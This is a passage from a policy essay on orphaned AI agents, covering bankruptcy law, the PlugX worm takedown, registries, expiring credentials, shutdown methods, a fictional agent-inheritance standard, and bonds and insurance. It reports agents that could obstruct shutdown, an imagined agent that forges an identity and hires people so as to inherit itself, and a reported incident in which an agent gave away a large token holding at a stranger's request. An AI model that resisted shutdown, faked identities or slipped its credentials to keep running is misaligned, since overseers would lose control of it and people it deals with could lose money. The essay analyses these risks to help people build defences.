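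A trustee might keep an agent running if it makes money, although in a liquidation this generally requires the court's permission. Suppose a trading agent earns $30 a day after its running costs, or $1,800 over 60 days. Having an accountant check on it for two hours a week at $200 an hour would cost about $3,400 over the same period. Only a fairly profitable agent would be worth supervising, and leaving one unsupervised would be risky. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), a receiver's negligence caused a fire, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave the victims' claims priority over those of ordinary creditors. People harmed by an agent that a trustee carelessly left running could probably claim the same priority.

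Selling the agent may bring in more, but the model provider's terms may not allow the shop to transfer its account, and privacy law may restrict the sale of customer data. Unlike the buyer of a well, the agent's buyer may receive a copy while the original keeps running on the shop's account, so the trustee has to shut down the original and cancel its credentials. Alberta's regulator could block the sale of Redwater's wells by refusing to transfer their licences, but a shop normally needs no licence to run an AI agent, so no official would check whether the buyer was fit to take it over.

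The shop's agent earns nothing and keeps promising refunds that the estate can't pay, so the trustee should switch it off. It would be wise to save its records first, because customers may need them to prove what it promised. The trustee should also act quickly, because a refund that the agent pays after the bankruptcy filing is probably an unauthorised transfer of the estate's money, and the trustee could ask the customer to return it.

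The trustee may be unable to stop an on-chain agent or empty its wallet if the agent's keys are sealed in secure hardware. The creditors might legally own the coins but would have no way to collect them.

With the court's approval, the trustee could also abandon a worthless agent under section 554. The agent would go back to the shop, which has no staff, and become orphaned. If the shop has listed the agent among its assets and the trustee does nothing with it, the law normally treats it as abandoned when the case closes. If the shop forgot to list it, the agent remains part of the estate, which may have nobody managing it until someone discovers the agent and asks the court to reopen the case.

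### Does *Midlantic* cover a harmful agent?

*Midlantic* would probably not stop a trustee from abandoning the furniture shop's agent. Customers who rely on the agent's false promises may lose money, but the ruling concerns laws that protect public health or safety. It is more likely to apply to an agent that adjusts the heating in a care home or answers patients' questions about medicines. Someone would still have to identify a safety law that abandonment would break and show that harm was imminent. The footnote excludes speculative risks, such as a general fear that an unsupervised agent might one day do something dangerous.

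If an agent did meet this test, the court's decision should be easier than it was for Quanta's oil. The New York clean-up cost $2.5 million, whereas cancelling an agent's credentials may take an afternoon. The Supreme Court noted that Quanta's trustee had not been required to take even fairly minor precautions, such as putting up fences and sealing tanks. Cancelling credentials is a similar precaution, and a judge could reasonably require it before approving the abandonment. Getting the question before a judge is harder. New York and New Jersey knew where the oil was and objected, but there may be no regulator who knows that the agent exists.

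An individual operator who goes bankrupt is in a position more like Kovacs's. Bankruptcy would probably cancel most of what the operator owed for the agent's past mistakes. But an order to stop the agent from sending more messages would probably survive, because it resembles the ban on further pollution that the Court left in place. The operator could also obey it without paying anyone, by switching the agent off.

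*Redwater*'s reasoning can probably help Canadian regulators outside oil and gas enforce their orders, according to Mondaq's *Expanding Redwater beyond oil and gas*. Canadian Lawyer's *Credit curtailment, consolidation among impacts of SCC's Redwater decision* reports that the Supreme Court of Canada has since refused to hear an appeal in a case about whether the rule applied to an insolvent gravel-pit operator, Mantle Materials, and to equipment that a lender had financed. But a regulator can use *Redwater* only to enforce a public duty, so Canada would first need a law requiring operators that close to shut down their AI agents.

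Such a law would cost lenders very little. If shutting down the shop's agent properly took $1,000 of a technician's time, the bank might recover $1,000 less, compared with the $1 million it lost to closure work in the oil company example. The law would do little for customers who had already lost money, because their refunds are private debts and they would still wait in the queue with the other creditors.

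## Who could find an orphaned agent and switch it off?

A law requiring businesses to shut down their agents when they close would still miss agents that their owners had forgotten. To stop a forgotten agent, someone has to notice it, trace it to an account or a machine, get the legal authority to act, shut it down, and check that no copies are still running. If each step worked 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. The closest well-documented precedent is abandoned malware.

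### The worm that outlived its operators

PlugX is a program that hackers use to control other people's Windows computers. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which an FBI agent wrote to obtain a search warrant, attributes one version to Mustang Panda, a group of hackers whom the Chinese government pays. This version is a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, in this case on USB flash drives. Opening an infected drive starts the worm without the user's knowledge. It installs itself, runs again whenever the computer starts, and infects any other drive plugged in later. It contacts a single internet address, written into its code, to get commands.

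Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes outbreaks as far apart as Papua New Guinea and Ghana. By September 2023 nothing was answering at the worm's control address. Aimé and Meslay took over the address for $7 on behalf of Sekoia, a French cybersecurity company, as they explain in *Unplugging PlugX* (2024). According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, they expected a few thousand infected machines to make contact. Instead, they received about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months the requests came from more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses active on a typical day. The daily figure is a better guide to the number of infected computers, because a computer's internet address can change many times in six months.

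Mustang Panda was still active in 2024, when the FBI says its targets included European shipping companies. But the hackers had lost or given up control of this worm, which kept spreading without them. The worm could not check who was sending its orders, so anyone who acquired the address could have used the infected computers to steal files. An orphaned AI agent that obeys whoever writes to it has much the same weakness.

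Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove the worm. It had a built-in command to delete itself, which they could trigger by sending every computer the same short reply. This left any infected flash drive untouched, so the computer could catch the worm again. They could also send a small program that cleaned both the computer and the drive, but the drive had to be plugged in at that moment, and the program would have to move and delete files on a stranger's property. They proposed letting each country's authorities decide what to do about the computers on its own networks.

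Sekoia built a website for the PlugX cleanup in a week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infected networks, 22 showed interest in cleaning them and ten went ahead, under the supervision of French prosecutors and police. The campaign sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 internet addresses. Those addresses were about 6 percent of the number that had been contacting Sekoia on a typical day, so most of the infected computers probably stayed infected.

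In the United States, the FBI needed a court's permission to change software on computers whose owners did not know about the infection. It used Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets one judge authorise remote searches across the country. The rule applies when the government is investigating a particular computer crime that has damaged computers in at least five federal court districts. The FBI tested the delete command to make sure it affected nothing else, and worked with French police to send it only to American computers. It obtained nine warrants, each lasting 14 days, between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. It then asked internet providers to tell the owners, because it knew only their internet addresses.

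Finding and controlling the worm cost very little, but 11 months passed between Sekoia's takeover of the address and the first American warrant. The warrant relied on a rule that the Justice Department (2021) had already used to remove hackers' tools from Microsoft email servers.

The rule would not cover most orphaned agents. The furniture shop's agent runs on a computer that the shop rented lawfully, and it has not damaged that computer. An agent that spread by breaking into other people's computers could be covered once it had reached computers in five districts, but the authority to stop an ordinary orphaned agent would have to come from elsewhere. The PlugX operation also depended on the worm's poor security. If only the operator can order an agent to stop, nobody can do so after the operator disappears, but letting anyone give the order would also let criminals give it. It is safer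 to arrange in advance for a trusted third party to have the power to stop the agent.

### Noticing and tracing an agent

The people who deal with an orphaned agent usually see its mistakes first. A customer of the furniture shop knows that a refund has not arrived, but can't tell whether the shop has closed or is just slow. The host knows whose card pays the bill, but has no reason to ask whether the shop is still in business. A host could find many orphans by comparing its business customers with the public register of dissolved companies, without reading anyone's data or watching what any agent does. This check would miss agents that belong to individuals, and agents whose owners are still registered but have forgotten them.

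Someone who has only received messages from an agent needs a way to find out whose it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for this purpose. One is identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions, as a number plate links a car to its registered keeper. Another is certification, a way to vouch for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID would hold this information for a single running copy, because copies of the same program can have different owners and behave differently.

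Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when the law requires. They also warn that people can strip identifying data from a message, and that an agent ID is useful only if the people and companies that deal with the agent can recognise the ID. An ID on the shop's agent would not help customers if their email services ignored it.

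Identity binding also leads only to the operator on record, which for an orphaned agent may be a dissolved company or a dead person. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a registration record should contain, including a unique identifier, the owner, the operator, the creation time, the permitted tools, and whether the agent may create other agents. To help with orphaned agents, the record should also name the host and someone besides the operator who can switch the agent off, such as an accountant or a relative.

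Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture called Autonomy Under Law, in which an independent registry would link every agent to an identified person or company. The public record would contain no names, and people could search it by agent but not by owner. That protects privacy, but it doesn't help a liquidator who knows the company and needs a list of its agents. The registrar would know who owned each agent and could disclose it where the law allowed, so the law should give liquidators and executors the right to ask.

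No such registry is in general use. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but Blycha and colleagues point out that most agents probably fall outside it and that it does not link a system's actions to its entry. They report that Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents, that a draft law in Vietnam would link software to its owner's electronic identity, and that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started work on the subject. They found no national digital identity scheme in force that covers agents.

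Technical standards are at a similar stage. Software companies already share methods for connecting agents to tools and to one another, and Microsoft's identity service for agents requires each one to have a human sponsor. But several proposals for controlling what agents are allowed to do are still Internet-Drafts, according to the references in *HGC* (2026), a paper on changing agent providers. These are working documents that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body, and they have no official standing. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) cites another draft, from August 2026, as work in progress. Blycha and colleagues note that the technology for verifiable identifiers is mature, but that no widely trusted body issues them to agents.

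Some careless or dishonest owners would probably not register their agents, so even a good registry would be incomplete. Reid and colleagues add that an agent with a bad reputation can return under a new identity unless its identity is persistent. Registration works best when important services refuse unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues say some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorised. If enough banks, marketplaces and government offices refused unregistered agents, honest operators would have good reason to register, and unregistered agents could do less damage.

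### Credentials that run out

If an agent's credentials expire automatically, nobody has to find the agent to cut off its access. If the furniture shop's credentials lasted 30 days and only the owner could renew them, the agent would lose access to the mailbox and the payment account within a month of the owner leaving.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the typical agent's credentials today as secrets that give broad access, work for whoever holds them and can be copied. Its design would keep keys in secure hardware and require a person to sign a limited grant of authority and approve certain actions individually. An orphaned agent under this system could not take any action that needed fresh approval.

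Short-lived credentials are a common recommendation, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* favours combining them with a permanent identity record. But short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft, and software often renews them automatically, so an agent may receive a new token every hour for years with nobody present. The paper's list of events that should end an agent's access includes a finished task, a leaked credential and a change of model, but not the owner's death or dissolution.

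Blycha and colleagues come closer with a "call-home clause", which they present as an answer to agents that outlive their owners. The clause, part of a machine-readable contract attached to a registered agent, requires the agent, or its entry in the system, to contact a central service on a set schedule or after a particular event. If the agent misses the deadline by more than an agreed margin, it loses its authority, and every organisation in the scheme refuses to deal with it.

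The clause as they describe it has a gap, though, because a call from the agent shows only that the agent is still working. The furniture shop's agent could call home every week for as long as the hosting lasted. To catch orphans, the contract has to require a response from a living operator. Emailing a renewal link to the shop would be unreliable, because the agent reads the shop's email and might click the link itself. A confirmation on the owner's phone, using a fingerprint or a PIN, would be much harder for the agent to give.

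Requiring credentials to be renewed more often stops orphaned agents sooner, but it gives active operators more chances to forget. If an operator disappears at a random moment and credentials last T days, the agent keeps its access for T/2 days on average and T days at most. The table assumes that an operator misses 1 percent of renewals.

| Time between renewals | Average time an orphan keeps its access | Chance that a living operator accidentally loses access in a year |
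|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 97% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 41% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 11% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 4% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1% |

Reminders and a week's grace period would prevent many accidental shutdowns, and an orphaned agent would run only a week longer. For an office agent that can spend money, renewal every 30 or 90 days seems reasonable. An agent that controls something dangerous may need a shorter period and a second person who can renew it, so that it doesn't shut down because one person is on holiday.

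Operators will also try to avoid the work. A firm with 500 agents and monthly renewals has to confirm 6,000 renewals a year, and somebody will probably write a script to do it or approve them all without looking. Every agent would then pass every check, including the agents nobody remembers. Requiring the person who renews an agent to state its purpose would make this a little harder, and auditors could compare the stated purpose with what the agent does.

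### Who can cut an agent off

If the agent's credentials have not expired, somebody has to intervene. A liquidator or executor may have the authority to do so but not the passwords. A host can usually stop the program in minutes, and its contract normally lets it suspend an account for non-payment or misuse. But if the bill is paid and the agent has broken no rule, the host may reasonably fear a lawsuit from an owner who is only temporarily away. Contracts could address this by letting the host suspend an agent after several unanswered warnings and evidence that the owner has died or, if it is a company, been dissolved.

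Other companies can also cut off part of what the agent needs.

| Who acts | What they can cut off | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The agent's access to its model | Timed jobs that need no model, or an agent set up to switch to another provider |
| Host | The program on that host's computers | Copies on other computers |
| Payment firm | The card or account that the agent uses | Anything already paid for, and any cryptocurrency |
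| Stablecoin issuer | That issuer's coins in the agent's wallet | Other cryptocurrency in the wallet |
| Email service or bank | The agent's account there | Everything it does elsewhere |

The host is usually the best choice to switch off an ordinary agent, since it can stop the whole program and keep the files as evidence. The tools for this are improving. Blycha and colleagues describe a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA that confines each agent to a sealed-off part of the computer. NVIDIA says that separate hardware can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to get out. The system protects only organisations that choose to run their agents inside it.

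An on-chain agent may have no host that can be asked to switch it off. Hu and Fangting point out that outsiders can still restrict its dealings with others, and they compare this to quarantine. Websites can remove it from their listings, and data services can refuse to supply it. The issuer of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, can freeze the coins in its wallet. If an agent with no income holds $500, including $400 in a stablecoin, and spends $4 a day, a freeze would leave it $100, enough for 25 days instead of 125. A freeze wouldn't affect an agent that kept all its money in ether, a cryptocurrency that no company issues.

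Changing a blockchain to stop an orphaned agent is very difficult. In 2016, stopping The DAO, a faulty program on the Ethereum blockchain, required a disputed change to the whole network. The people who run a blockchain are unlikely to agree to such a change for one orphaned agent.

Stopping an agent also does not always end the owner's responsibility for it. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English case about a man who had presented another person as authorised to act for him. His insanity ended that person's authority, but a trader who had not heard of this could still hold him to a deal that person made for him. Whoever shuts down the furniture shop's agent should therefore tell its customers and suppliers, because another copy of the agent, or someone using its old credentials, might still make promises in the shop's name.

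### When people depend on the agent

Some orphaned agents do useful work, and switching them off can do more harm than leaving them on for a while. Suppose a software firm closes and leaves behind an agent that orders stock for 200 small pharmacies. An immediate shutdown would cost each pharmacy about $300 in emergency orders and staff time, or $60,000 in total. The pharmacies need 14 days to find a replacement. If the unsupervised agent's mistakes cost $500 a day, waiting would cost $7,000, so giving the pharmacies notice is better. If a fault were costing $10,000 a day, waiting would cost $140,000, and somebody should stop the agent at once.

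In general, a delay is worthwhile if

harm per day × days of notice < cost of a sudden shutdown

The harm per day is hard to estimate when nobody has been watching the agent. Someone would have to check its orders during those 14 days and pay its bills, as the Australian government had to keep a crew on the *Northern Endeavour* after the company that owned it collapsed.

Blycha and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system reduces the agent's authority instead of removing it all. The pharmacies' agent might keep placing routine orders but lose the power to change suppliers or spend more than usual. The sequence in which an agent loses its powers matters. The furniture shop's agent should lose access to the mailbox and the payment account before the order records, so that it never writes to customers without being able to check what they bought.

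The legal scholar Noam Kolt, cited by Blycha and colleagues, warns that some agents may also be able to obstruct attempts to shut them down, and that stopping one agent may mean stopping every other agent it has created. Cancelling an agent's credentials from outside is safer than asking it to stop, because cancellation does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

### Checking for copies

Stopping the visible program may not be enough. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the worm was nearly unstoppable because it spread on flash drives, and an infected drive could lie in a drawer for years before someone used it again. Copies of an agent can survive too. The furniture shop's web designer may have a test version on a laptop, or the host may restore the program from a backup after a fault.

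Cancelling the agent's credentials disables every copy that uses the same key. It can also reveal copies, because any request made with the shop's key after the model provider cancels it means that a copy is still running. Keeping keys in secure hardware, as *Agent Authenticator* proposes, would make this simpler, since a copy on another machine could not take the key with it.

A lack of requests is weaker evidence. If a copy acts at random, on average once every m days, the chance that it stays silent for t days is

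e^(−t/m)

A copy that acts about once a month has a 37 percent chance of staying silent for 30 days, but only a 5 percent chance for 90. An agent that prepares quarterly financial statements could go unnoticed for longer than a month, so whoever shuts down an agent should keep watching its old accounts for several months.

Blycha and colleagues would require every new copy to register as a child of the agent that made it, with no more authority than its parent. Cancelling the parent's authority would also cancel the child's. An unregistered copy would have no valid credentials, so organisations in the scheme would refuse to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would not stop someone from copying an open-weight model onto a computer outside it. Their scheme is still mostly a design. They have begun simulations to measure how much harm it prevents but have not yet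 published results.

### A fictional law of inheritance for agents

All these methods require someone outside the agent who can refuse it something. Hu and Fangting ask what could be done on a blockchain, where there may be no such person. They answer with ERC-42424, a fictional draft Ethereum standard from 2035. They published it on a website that closely imitates the real register of Ethereum standards, but nobody has adopted it.

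The fictional standard requires every on-chain agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When the owner dies, a register of deaths notifies the agent, and the heir has a limited time to claim it. If the heir does not claim it in time, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool, much as a dissolved British company's property passes to the Crown. The system needs reliable proof that the owner is dead. It also needs proof that the heir is a real person, because an agent could otherwise name a second wallet of its own as heir.

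Hu and Fangting then attack their own proposal, using large language models to help play both sides. Someone could forge or buy proof that a living owner had died and take over her agents before she found out. Someone holding a dead owner's keys could hide the death and keep the agent's earnings. The most disturbing possibility is murder, because if a valuable agent automatically changes hands when a particular person dies, somebody would profit from that death and could collect without going to court.

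The next version of their standard makes fraud harder. Several independent witnesses must confirm a death, and they lose a deposit if they lie. The supposedly dead owner has time to object, and the standard delays the transfer so that others can challenge it. Each improvement brings back the registrars, notaries and courts that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. Each also makes a verified human identity more valuable, which gives people more reason to fake one.

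In the final attack, the agent appears to follow the rules. It buys identity documents on the black market for an invented person, hires people through an online job site to pass the biometric checks, and names the invented person as its heir. When the real owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself, and the official record shows a law-abiding agent with a human owner. Hu and Fangting see no end to this contest, because the agent can keep looking for ways to pass each stronger identity check.

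An imagined attack shows only that something is possible. Most of today's agents struggle to sell an essay, and creating a false identity would be harder. But people already fake and conceal deaths to commit inheritance and pension fraud, and the same deceptions would threaten any real system that acted on reports of death, including a host that closed dead customers' accounts.

Some of these dangers come from the decision to pass the agent on. Hu and Fangting chose inheritance because they assume that nobody can switch off an on-chain agent. If a host can switch the agent off, doing so when its owner dies leaves a forger much less to steal, although a competitor might still fake a death to get rid of a rival's agent. Requiring the owner to renew the agent's access regularly also removes the need to prove a death, since the access lapses unless somebody shows that the owner is alive. Renewal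 would not stop the agent in their last scene, which could pay the same hired people to confirm every month that its imaginary owner was well.

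## Could AI operators be made to post bonds or carry insurance?

Regular renewal limits how long an orphaned agent can keep doing damage, but it doesn't compensate anyone who has already lost money. Regulators of wells and mines collect money from operators in advance to cover damage they may leave behind, and a government could ask the same of companies that deploy AI agents. The right amount depends on what the money has to cover.

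### What would the bond pay for?

A well bond normally pays for closing the well, and a farmer whose water the well has already polluted has to look elsewhere for compensation. That makes sense for wells, because plugging is expensive and prevents much of the later harm. Closing an agent is usually cheap. If a bond covered only the $1,000 cost of shutting down the furniture shop's agent, customers waiting for refunds would get none of it. The harm that an agent does between its operator's disappearance and its shutdown may be many times larger. A useful bond therefore has to cover both:

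bond = closure cost + (agents × incidents per agent per day × average loss × days until shutdown)

Suppose a company runs 200 agents. Each one causes a harmful incident about once in 1,000 days, and the average incident costs somebody $2,000. Together they do an average of $400 of harm a day. If the company disappears, the expected harm is $36,000 if the agents run for another 90 days, or $2,800 if their credentials expire after 7 days. Adding $10,000 to close down all 200 agents would bring the bond to $46,000 in the first case and $12,800 in the second.

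The number of days should be the longest that the agents could run alone, because an operator may vanish the day after renewing the agents' credentials. This figure is also the easiest for a regulator to check. Shortening it from 90 days to 7 cuts the bond by $33,200, but if a surety charges 2 percent a year, the operator saves only $664 a year. That may not be enough to persuade a busy company to shorten the period, so a regulator might also have to set a maximum.

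The rate of incidents is much harder to estimate. Li, an insurance actuary, gives two reasons in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*: agents leave little record of what they did, and they do not always behave the same way in the same situation. Orphaned agents add another difficulty, because insurers' data will come mostly from agents with attentive owners, who cancel false invoices and reverse bad decisions. The same mistakes will probably cause larger losses when an agent has no owner.

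### Why an average is not enough

Even if the expected loss is estimated correctly, a bond of that size would often be too small. The 200 agents would cause 18 incidents in 90 days on average, but if the incidents are independent, there is a 44 percent chance of more than 18. For frequent small losses, adding a margin solves this problem. A reserve of $60,000, enough for 30 incidents, would cover the harm more than 99 percent of the time.

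A bond set at the average loss works less well when losses are rare and very large. Suppose the same agents never cause small losses but have a 0.36 percent chance of causing a single loss of $10 million during the 90 days. The average loss is still $36,000. A bond of that size would almost always go unused, and if the loss did occur, it would cover only 0.36 percent of it. Even a $1 million bond would cover only 10 percent.

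Agents can turn a small request into a large loss. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde. A stranger asked it for about $320 in cryptocurrency, and it sent its entire holding of one token, which its operator valued at about $450,000. An estimate based on the size of a typical payment would have understated the loss by a factor of 1,400.

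Insurance can cover rare losses with less money set aside than separate bonds would require. If 1,000 operators each had a 0.36 percent chance of a $10 million loss, an insurer would expect three or four such losses. A fund of $90 million would be enough more than 99 percent of the time. That is $90,000 per operator, compared with $10 million each for separate bonds. But this works only if the losses are independent, and many agents run on the same few AI models. If a faulty update caused a $10 million loss for each of 100 operators in the same week, the insurer would owe $1 billion. Sureties for coal mines face the same problem when one company owns many of the mines they guarantee.

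### Escrow and collateral for each job

Researchers have begun to design ways of setting aside money to cover AI agents' mistakes. These designs are mostly meant for ordinary failures, so a further test of each is whether it would still pay out after the operator had disappeared.

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a payment standard for jobs that people give to agents. In their example, Andy asks his AI assistant to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The assistant finds another agent that offers this service, and the two sign an agreement with a $2 fee. The assistant puts the fee into escrow, where a third party holds it until somebody has checked the work.

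Escrow protects the fee but not the $10, because the service needs that money before it can do the exchange. The service therefore asks an underwriter, a company that takes on risk for a price, to guarantee the $10. The underwriter charges Andy 20 cents and requires the service to post $1 as collateral. Once Andy has paid and the service has posted its collateral, the $10 goes to the service. The service then submits the bank's receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the agreement. If they match, the service gets its fee and its collateral back. If the money didn't go where it was supposed to, the service can lose its collateral, and Andy can claim his loss up to an agreed limit. A service that refuses to post collateral can do the job only if Andy agrees to bear the whole risk.

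This arrangement should still pay out if the service's operator disappears halfway through a job, because outsiders hold the fee and the collateral, and the underwriter owes the rest. Although the paper doesn't highlight it, the standard also prevents Andy's assistant from releasing any more of his money if he dies, because a human has to sign to buy or decline the guarantee. This safeguard fails if Andy has given the assistant his signing key.

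The main gap is that the standard protects only people who signed an agreement for a particular job. Someone who receives a false invoice from an orphaned agent has signed no agreement, so they have no claim under the standard.

Hua, Peng and colleagues tested the design only in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. With premiums equal to the expected loss, users lost 61 percent less than without a guarantee. With premiums twice as high, they lost 24 percent less, because the share of jobs with a guarantee fell from 45 percent to 13 percent. The underwriter ended with a $1,412 deficit at the lower premium, although the simulation gave it perfect knowledge of each job's risk. Adding a 10 percent margin turned this into a surplus of $3,419.

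A premium with no margin should break even on average, so a deficit in a single run is partly bad luck. But an underwriter with no margin will eventually face a string of losses it can't pay. The percentages deserve less weight, because Hua, Peng and colleagues invented the failure rates and the behaviour of the buyers and sellers.

### A reserve that pays when nobody answers

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues start from the problem that the company a victim is claiming against usually holds the evidence. Under their scheme, a company that offers an agent first records a promise in a program on a blockchain, for example that the agent will email only people on a certain list. It also sets a payout for each breach and deposits a reserve. In their example, the payout is 0.1 ether and the reserve is 1 ether, enough for ten claims.

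While the agent works, software records each action it takes and sends the user a signed code that depends on all the records so far. If the company later alters a record, the records no longer match the codes. A user who thinks the agent has broken the promise files a claim and puts down a small deposit, which is meant to discourage frivolous claims. The company then has three days to send its records to an independent verifier. If the records show a breach, the user gets the payout and the deposit back; otherwise, the company keeps the deposit.

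The three-day deadline makes the scheme unusually suitable for orphaned agents, because a company that sends nothing by then loses automatically. In an ordinary lawsuit, a vanished defendant is mainly a problem for the claimant. The company also can't withdraw its reserve until it has formally retired the promise, waited 30 days and settled any open claims. If the operator dies without retiring the promise, the reserve stays locked, but users normally have to file a claim within 30 days of their session with the agent closing. There is no deadline if the session never closes properly, perhaps because the company's computers failed.

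But the automatic win can also pay people the agent never harmed. The company's computers may keep answering claims for a while with nobody there, but once they stop, every registered user who files a claim in time will win. The first ten claimants would share the 1 ether, and a real victim who claimed eleventh would go unpaid because nobody would top up the reserve. The agent could keep running even with the reserve empty. A regulator using this design should cut off the agent when its reserve falls below a minimum, and give victims a period in which to claim before dividing the money.

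A dishonest operator could also empty the reserve before leaving. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge that a company could deliberately make its agent break a promise to an account the company controls, then collect the payout. They point out that everyone would see the empty reserve and the company would lose its reputation. That would deter a company that plans to stay in business, but one that is about to close, like the oil company with three nearly depleted wells, has little reason to protect its reputation.

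The tests of this scheme are more substantial. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues used recorded runs from three standard sets of tasks to check how many runs with a breach their software would catch.

| Test | Runs with a breach | Caught with ordinary records | Caught with fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that trick an agent | 427 | 93% | Not tested |
| Customer service for an airline and a shop | 274 | 18% | 60% |
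| Office work | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | 709 | 64% | 80% |

The last figure counts the attacks at their ordinary rate. The overall result overstates how well the software would do for an agent like the furniture shop's, because most of the breaches came from the attack test. In customer service, the software missed four in five breaches with ordinary records, mainly because customers consented in conversation and nothing recorded their consent in a form a program could check. It also wrongly reported a breach in about 7 percent of the runs that had none. The payment system worked in 16 trial claims on a real blockchain network, and recording a session cost less than a cent.

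In the same runs, the rate of breaches varied widely with the model and the task. One model broke a rule in 93 percent of the customer-service runs, another in 75 percent, and a third in 13 percent of the office tasks. Most breaches do not cost anyone $2,000, but a regulator who used a single breach rate for all agents would badly misjudge many of them.

The scheme would not have helped the furniture shop's customers much, because it can check the amount of a refund the agent pays but not whether a sentence in an email counts as a promise the shop will never keep.

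### Coins that belong to the agent

Under both of those schemes, a company would put up the money. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) considers agents that hold their own cryptocurrency and describes three ways to pay for the harm they do. A human sponsor could be fully liable, every agent could carry insurance, or the agent could stake its own coins, locking them up and losing them if it causes damage. An agent with a poor record would have to stake more. Xu recommends starting with liable sponsors and moving gradually towards insurance and stakes. An insurer would pay the victim first and then try to recover the money from the sponsor, anyone who had certified the agent, or the agent's stake.

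The stake would survive the operator's disappearance because it belongs to the agent. If the owner of an on-chain agent has died, the stake may be the only money a victim can reach without breaking into the wallet. However, Xu reports no tests and leaves several practical questions open. Someone has to report the harm to the blockchain, which Xu recognises as an unsolved problem for events in the physical world. The coins may also lose half their value in a month. Agents in this design create their own identities, so one with a bad record could start again under a new name with a newcomer's stake.

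Xu also suggests that an agent could stake its reputation instead of money. That may discourage an agent that needs future customers from causing harm, but it wouldn't provide money to compensate victims.

Moving away from liable sponsors would be a mistake in the case of orphaned agents. Xu worries that liable sponsors will control their agents tightly and limit what they can do, but tight control also makes an owner remember to switch an agent off. If the agent's stake replaced the owner's liability, the owner could abandon the agent and lose only the staked coins, just as a company with a $10,000 bond can abandon a well that would cost $50,000 to clean up.

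| Scheme | Who can claim | Does it pay after the operator has gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow, collateral and underwriter | A customer with a signed agreement for the job | Yes, for jobs already under guarantee |
| Reserve behind a registered promise | A registered user of the agent | Yes, for claims made in time, until the reserve is empty |
| Coins staked by the agent | Anyone harmed, if somebody can verify the claim | Yes, up to the value of the coins |

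### Would compulsory insurance work better?

Insurance can cover strangers as well as customers, and it can pay for losses far larger than any operator could deposit. But a typical liability policy lasts a year, and an operator that has disappeared won't renew it. Many business policies also cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. If the furniture shop's policy ends in March and its agent sends a ruinous message in May, there may be no cover.

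To keep an agent from running after its insurance ends, a government could require whoever issues the agent's credentials not to extend them beyond the policy's last day. The insurer would also have to accept claims for some time after that date, with the operator paying for the extension in advance. Without a link between credentials and insurance, compulsory insurance would mainly cover harm from agents whose operators are still around.

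The most thorough study of compulsory insurance for AI, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, covers the companies that develop the most advanced models. It examines which of them would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay, if they suddenly owed $20 billion. It uses that figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Its author works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

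Ability to pay varies by company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay. Smaller developers such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue probably could not. The paper's assessment was uncertain for OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors, and somewhat more favourable for xAI because of Elon Musk's wealth and the company's large supercomputer. These judgements rest on mid-2025 figures, including the paper's estimate of about $2 billion for Anthropic's annualised revenue, and are out of date for the fastest-growing companies.

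The paper concludes that if these companies take too little care, a shortage of assets is less to blame than the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that safety research costs one company money but benefits its rivals too. It suggests that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk would probably not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Insurance might still help, because an insurer can require precautions from every company it covers. The paper therefore favours compulsory cover for catastrophes only, from a specialised insurer that the developers might own jointly, over a broad requirement with low limits.

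Most operators of agents have far less money than these developers. The furniture shop couldn't pay a $20,000 judgment, let alone one for $20 billion, so Shavell's original problem remains central for small operators. The paper also argues that there is little need for compulsory insurance against frequent, small accidents, since customers leave a company whose product keeps failing. That argument doesn't extend to orphaned agents, because they have no owner to notice that customers are leaving and repair the agent.

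### Insurers are excluding AI

When the paper appeared in December 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover the kinds of AI accident that had happened by then. According to the paper, this could change quickly if insurers began to exclude AI. Several insurers have since taken steps to exclude it.

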